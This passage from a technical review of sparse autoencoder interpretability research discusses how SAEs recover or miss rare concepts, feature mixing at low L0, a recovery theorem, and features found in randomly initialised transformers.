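Matching Pursuit SAEs have the lowest reconstruction error but match the true concepts poorly. When the same number of concepts share fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstruct the data better but match the concepts less well. A feature can therefore reduce the error through accidental overlaps between directions, without representing a concept. Tests like SAE stitching treat a lower error as a sign that a feature adds something new, so they could be misled by such features, although they used simpler encoders.

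On the benchmark, BatchTopK SAEs and especially Matryoshka SAEs also had many very rare features when L0 was 15, less than half the true value. These are the features mentioned earlier that counted as dead over a million samples, even with an auxiliary loss, but still fired now and then. According to *SynthSAEBench*, they suggest that training settled into poor local minima, solutions that small changes to the weights can't improve even though better ones exist.

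The benchmark doesn't report a separate comparison of these features with the true concepts. But a detector of a concept that occurs in 1 in 2,000 inputs would fire about 500 times in a million samples, so a feature that never fires in that many samples isn't a working detector of any concept on the list. Its direction could still resemble one. This supports calling these features leftovers. The argument doesn't extend to language models, where concepts may be far rarer.

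Changing the auxiliary loss revived some of the dead features in these Matryoshka SAEs. The usual loss trains all dead features on the small error left by the full dictionary. The first group has only 128 features, so it leaves a much larger error. The improved loss trains the dead features in each group on the error left by the reconstruction up to that group. This reduced the number of dead features, though some remained, and improved the SAE's quality scores, most clearly at low L0. Some of the revived features therefore probably learned true concepts.

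### Which concepts SAEs miss

The concepts in *SynthSAEBench* are too common to show what happens to very rare ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,200 independent concepts, placed at random in 100 dimensions, with frequencies from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000 spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. An average input contained about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, so they had room for every concept.

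TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the others only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered concepts were among the most frequent. If each design had recovered concepts strictly in order of frequency, the rarest one recovered would have appeared in about 1 in 1,100 inputs for TopK and 1 in 35 for the others.

In the three weaker designs, about 2,900 features were left over after each recovered concept was matched to one feature. These must be near-copies of other features or point in directions that match no concept closely. The extra features did not represent the rare concepts, even though the data contained them.

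Recovery also depends on the type of autoencoder. When Korznikov and colleagues made all concepts equally common, each appearing in 1 in 160 inputs, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200. They attribute the difference to TopK's stricter limit on active features per input, which leaves fewer ways to reconstruct the activations with the wrong directions.

The small number of dimensions also makes rare concepts unusually hard to detect. A concept present with strength 1 adds about 1 to the score of a feature that points along its direction. The 20 or so other concepts add random amounts, with a combined standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100} = 0.45$. A feature that fires at scores above 1 therefore fires by mistake on about 1.3% of inputs. If its concept occurs once in 100,000 inputs, the feature fires by mistake more than 2,000 times for every correct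 firing.

With 100 concepts present in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation would be 0.16, and such mistakes would almost never happen. The experiment therefore probably overstates how many rare concepts an SAE would miss in a large language model. The bias towards frequent concepts is more likely to occur there too, since it also follows from the loss.

### Mixed directions when L0 is too low

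Even when an SAE has a feature for a concept, the feature's direction can be wrong. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows how this happens when an SAE is limited to fewer features per input than there are concepts present.

Their smallest experiment has five concepts with perpendicular directions, each present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first concept tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions correctly. Another SAE started from this correct solution, but with its L0 set to 1.8. Training moved it away from the solution, and the features for the other four concepts each took on part of the first concept's direction. When the first concept instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the four features took on a negative part of its direction.

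The earlier formula for the decoder update explains the positive case. Suppose a rare concept has direction $a$ and a common one has direction $b$, perpendicular to $a$, and that both have length 1. On a share $m$ of the inputs where the rare feature fires, the common concept is also present but its own feature does not fire, because the SAE has reached its limit. The average that remains for the rare feature to reconstruct is then $a + mb$, and its decoder direction moves towards this. Its cosine with the common direction becomes

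$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+m^2}}$$

which is 0.45 for $m = 0.5$ and 0.71 for $m = 1$. The rare feature would look like a variant of the common one, although the two concepts only occur together. Two rare features with the same common companion would also resemble each other, with a cosine of 0.2 for $m = 0.5$.

Mixing lowers the reconstruction error, so an SAE with mixed features scores better on the usual measure of quality. In a larger experiment with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared a trained SAE with one they built from the correct directions, both with an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, and the one they built had 4.88. Every feature in the trained SAE was mixed, and the features for frequent concepts were affected most. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many features remained correct.

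To find the right L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how strongly arbitrary inputs project onto the decoder directions. If features are clean, most directions barely overlap with any given input, whereas directions that mix features overlap with many inputs. In the larger experiment, this overlap was smallest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 selected by this method also gave the best results when single features were used to detect labelled concepts. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

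If that is right, cosine similarity alone is weaker evidence for a variant than it appears. A rare feature's similarity to a common one has to be higher than is typical within its own dictionary, not just higher than chance for random directions. Training another SAE with a higher L0 would also help, because similarity that comes from mixing should shrink once the common feature can fire alongside the rare one. The rarest concept in these experiments occurs in 5% of inputs, so the experiments don't show how strong the mixing is for very rare features.

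### When a rare concept should be recoverable

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a mathematical condition for recovery. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list of $M$ concepts, which they call atoms. Let $p_i$ be the frequency of concept $i$, and number the concepts from most to least frequent. A dictionary with $m$ features has room for the first $m$, and the frequencies of the rest add up to the tail mass

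$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

Their theorem guarantees that the dictionary recovers concept $i$ if $p_i \ge C\,T(m)$, where the constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Roughly, missing concept $i$ adds an error proportional to $p_i$, while the best possible dictionary has an error on the order of $T(m)$. If $p_i$ is much larger than $T(m)$, a dictionary that misses the concept can't be close to the best one.

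The guarantee therefore depends on both the rare concept's frequency and the combined frequency of all the concepts that don't fit in the dictionary. If a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank and $C$ is 1, then with a dictionary of a million features, the theorem would cover only the 1,000 most frequent concepts, because the thousandth is about as frequent as everything beyond the millionth combined. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In simulations with 3,072 or 4,096 concepts, Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered a much larger share than the theorem guarantees.

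The theorem also requires an L0 equal to $K$ and a dictionary whose average loss over the whole distribution is within a constant factor of the best possible. It does not specify how many samples are enough to train such a dictionary. A concept can therefore meet the frequency condition and still be missing because the SAE was trained on too few examples.

Any two concepts must also sometimes occur apart, which excludes a rare concept that only occurs with a common one. For families with one parent and two children, a second theorem guarantees that the dictionary recovers when each concept is present, but not its direction. If $z_p$ and $z_c$ are the strengths of the parent and child, and $a_p$ and $a_c$ their directions, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

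$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

Both sides have the same reconstruction and the same features active on every input. If the true directions are perpendicular, the child's learned direction has a cosine of 0 with the parent's for $\lambda = 0$ but −0.71 for $\lambda = 1$. A TopK loss has the same value for both solutions. For a rare concept that always accompanies a common one, the decoder cosine may therefore be partly arbitrary even if the dictionary detects both concepts perfectly.

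Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two real models that turn whole texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE, and more active features were more likely to persist. Larger SAEs kept a similar number of broad features and added a longer tail of narrow ones. This is evidence against the idea that widening an SAE mainly splits existing features into smaller ones.

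They also found splitting that reversed as dictionaries grew. In a dictionary of 2,048 features, none reliably fired on all words starting with "a". Features for "ab", "ap" and "as" each contained part of the general "a" direction. In the largest dictionary, a general feature returned alongside the narrow ones. The median cosine similarity among features for letter prefixes fell from 0.144 at 32,768 features to 0.008 at 131,072.

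L0 also rose with width in these experiments. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the higher L0 too, the general feature was no longer temporarily lost. Some apparent variants may therefore result from a tight limit on L0, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would predict, and may become separate narrow-concept features when the limit is looser.

### Features from untrained language models

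Even a clean feature with a good description may not reflect anything the language model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. One kind of copy had the weights from before training. In others, random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced the trained weights, and the embeddings (the vectors that represent each input token) were either replaced too or left as trained.

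As a control, they also ran the trained models with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, so the input no longer contained any consistent information about the text.

The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe them. They then gave the model passages with some tokens marked and had it use the description to classify whether the marks showed where the feature fired. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too.

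A random network can preserve much of the structure in its input. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$, which has the same sparse coefficients $z$ but different directions. A token that always has the same embedding can therefore remain detectable after many random layers. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect explains their results.

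In randomised models, a feature's strongest activations tended to fall on one token or a few, while in trained models they spread over more tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features.

This matters for rare features because a feature that detects a single uncommon token fires rarely, is easy to describe and can exist without any learning. If a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the average token makes up 1 in 50,000 of the text. A single-token feature does track a real property of the input, and the trained model may use it, but a high description score doesn't show that the model learned the concept. Stronger evidence would be the feature firing on several words with the same meaning, or on a word in one sense but not another.

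Other results suggest that trained and random models can be told apart. Bricken and colleagues found clearly different description scores for trained and random one-layer models. Heap and colleagues later found a larger gap on small Pythia models than on large ones. They also cite work on chess models, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure after training, and suggest that chess differs because its useful concepts need not be rare.

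*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, includes a direct follow-up. SAEs on the trained model did much better than SAEs on the random model at detecting labelled concepts with a few features and at removing a misleading cue from a classifier. Their description scores were only slightly higher, and the SAEs on the random model did better on a test of whether removing features affects only the intended concept. Classifiers that used the activations directly were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so part of the advantage in detection came from the activations themselves.

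The replies suggest that description scores are poor evidence of learning, but that other tests can detect it. Retraining the SAE may be one such test, since few features returned when Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights. Heap and colleagues do not make the broader claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

Features can also have good descriptions when parts of the SAE are left untrained. Korznikov and colleagues used trained language models but fixed parts of the SAE at their random starting values. When they fixed all encoder directions in a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, about 30% of the sampled features still had description scores above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Inputs with similar content tend to have similar activations, so even a random direction can select related inputs if its threshold is high. The inputs that activate a leftover feature could therefore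 appear to share a meaning.

The closest match to normal training came from SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. Their average description score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. This is less surprising than it may seem, because the limit still allows a direction to have a cosine of 0.6 with something meaningful, which is far above chance in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. When the decoder directions could not move at all, a JumpReLU SAE explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%.

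### What the synthetic data assume

Researchers choose the number, frequencies and directions of the concepts in synthetic data, and these choices affect what the SAE can learn.

| Experiment | Concepts | Dimensions | Present per input | Rarest concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthSAEBench* | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, unequal frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | about 1 in 316,000 |
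| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, larger experiment | 50 | 100 | 11 | 1 in 20 |

None of these experiments includes a concept as rare as one in a million. Nobody knows how many such concepts a language model represents, so the share of rare features that are leftovers in synthetic data is not an estimate of the share in real dictionaries.

The choice of directions matters even more for variants. In all three experiments, the directions are random or close to perpendicular, so the list has no deliberate pairs like $u + \delta$ and $u - \delta$. Two learned features with very similar directions are therefore almost always a mistake in these experiments, but in a language model they could correctly represent two closely related concepts. The experiments also assume that each concept has a single direction, but some concepts in language models may vary smoothly, as in the earlier circle example.

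A failure on synthetic data is easier to interpret than a success. If an SAE design can't recover concepts that meet its assumptions, there is little reason to expect it to recover concepts in a language model. *SynthSAEBench* uses this argument, but the argument is weaker for experiments that pack concepts more tightly than a real model would.

A synthetic test aimed at rare features would need very rare concepts and pairs of concepts with nearly parallel directions. At the training speed SynthSAEBench reports, training a dictionary of 4,096 features on a billion samples would take about an hour and a half on one graphics processor. The samples would include about 1,000 examples of each one-in-a-million concept. Researchers could check whether each rare feature had learned a rare concept, repeated a common one or learned nothing.
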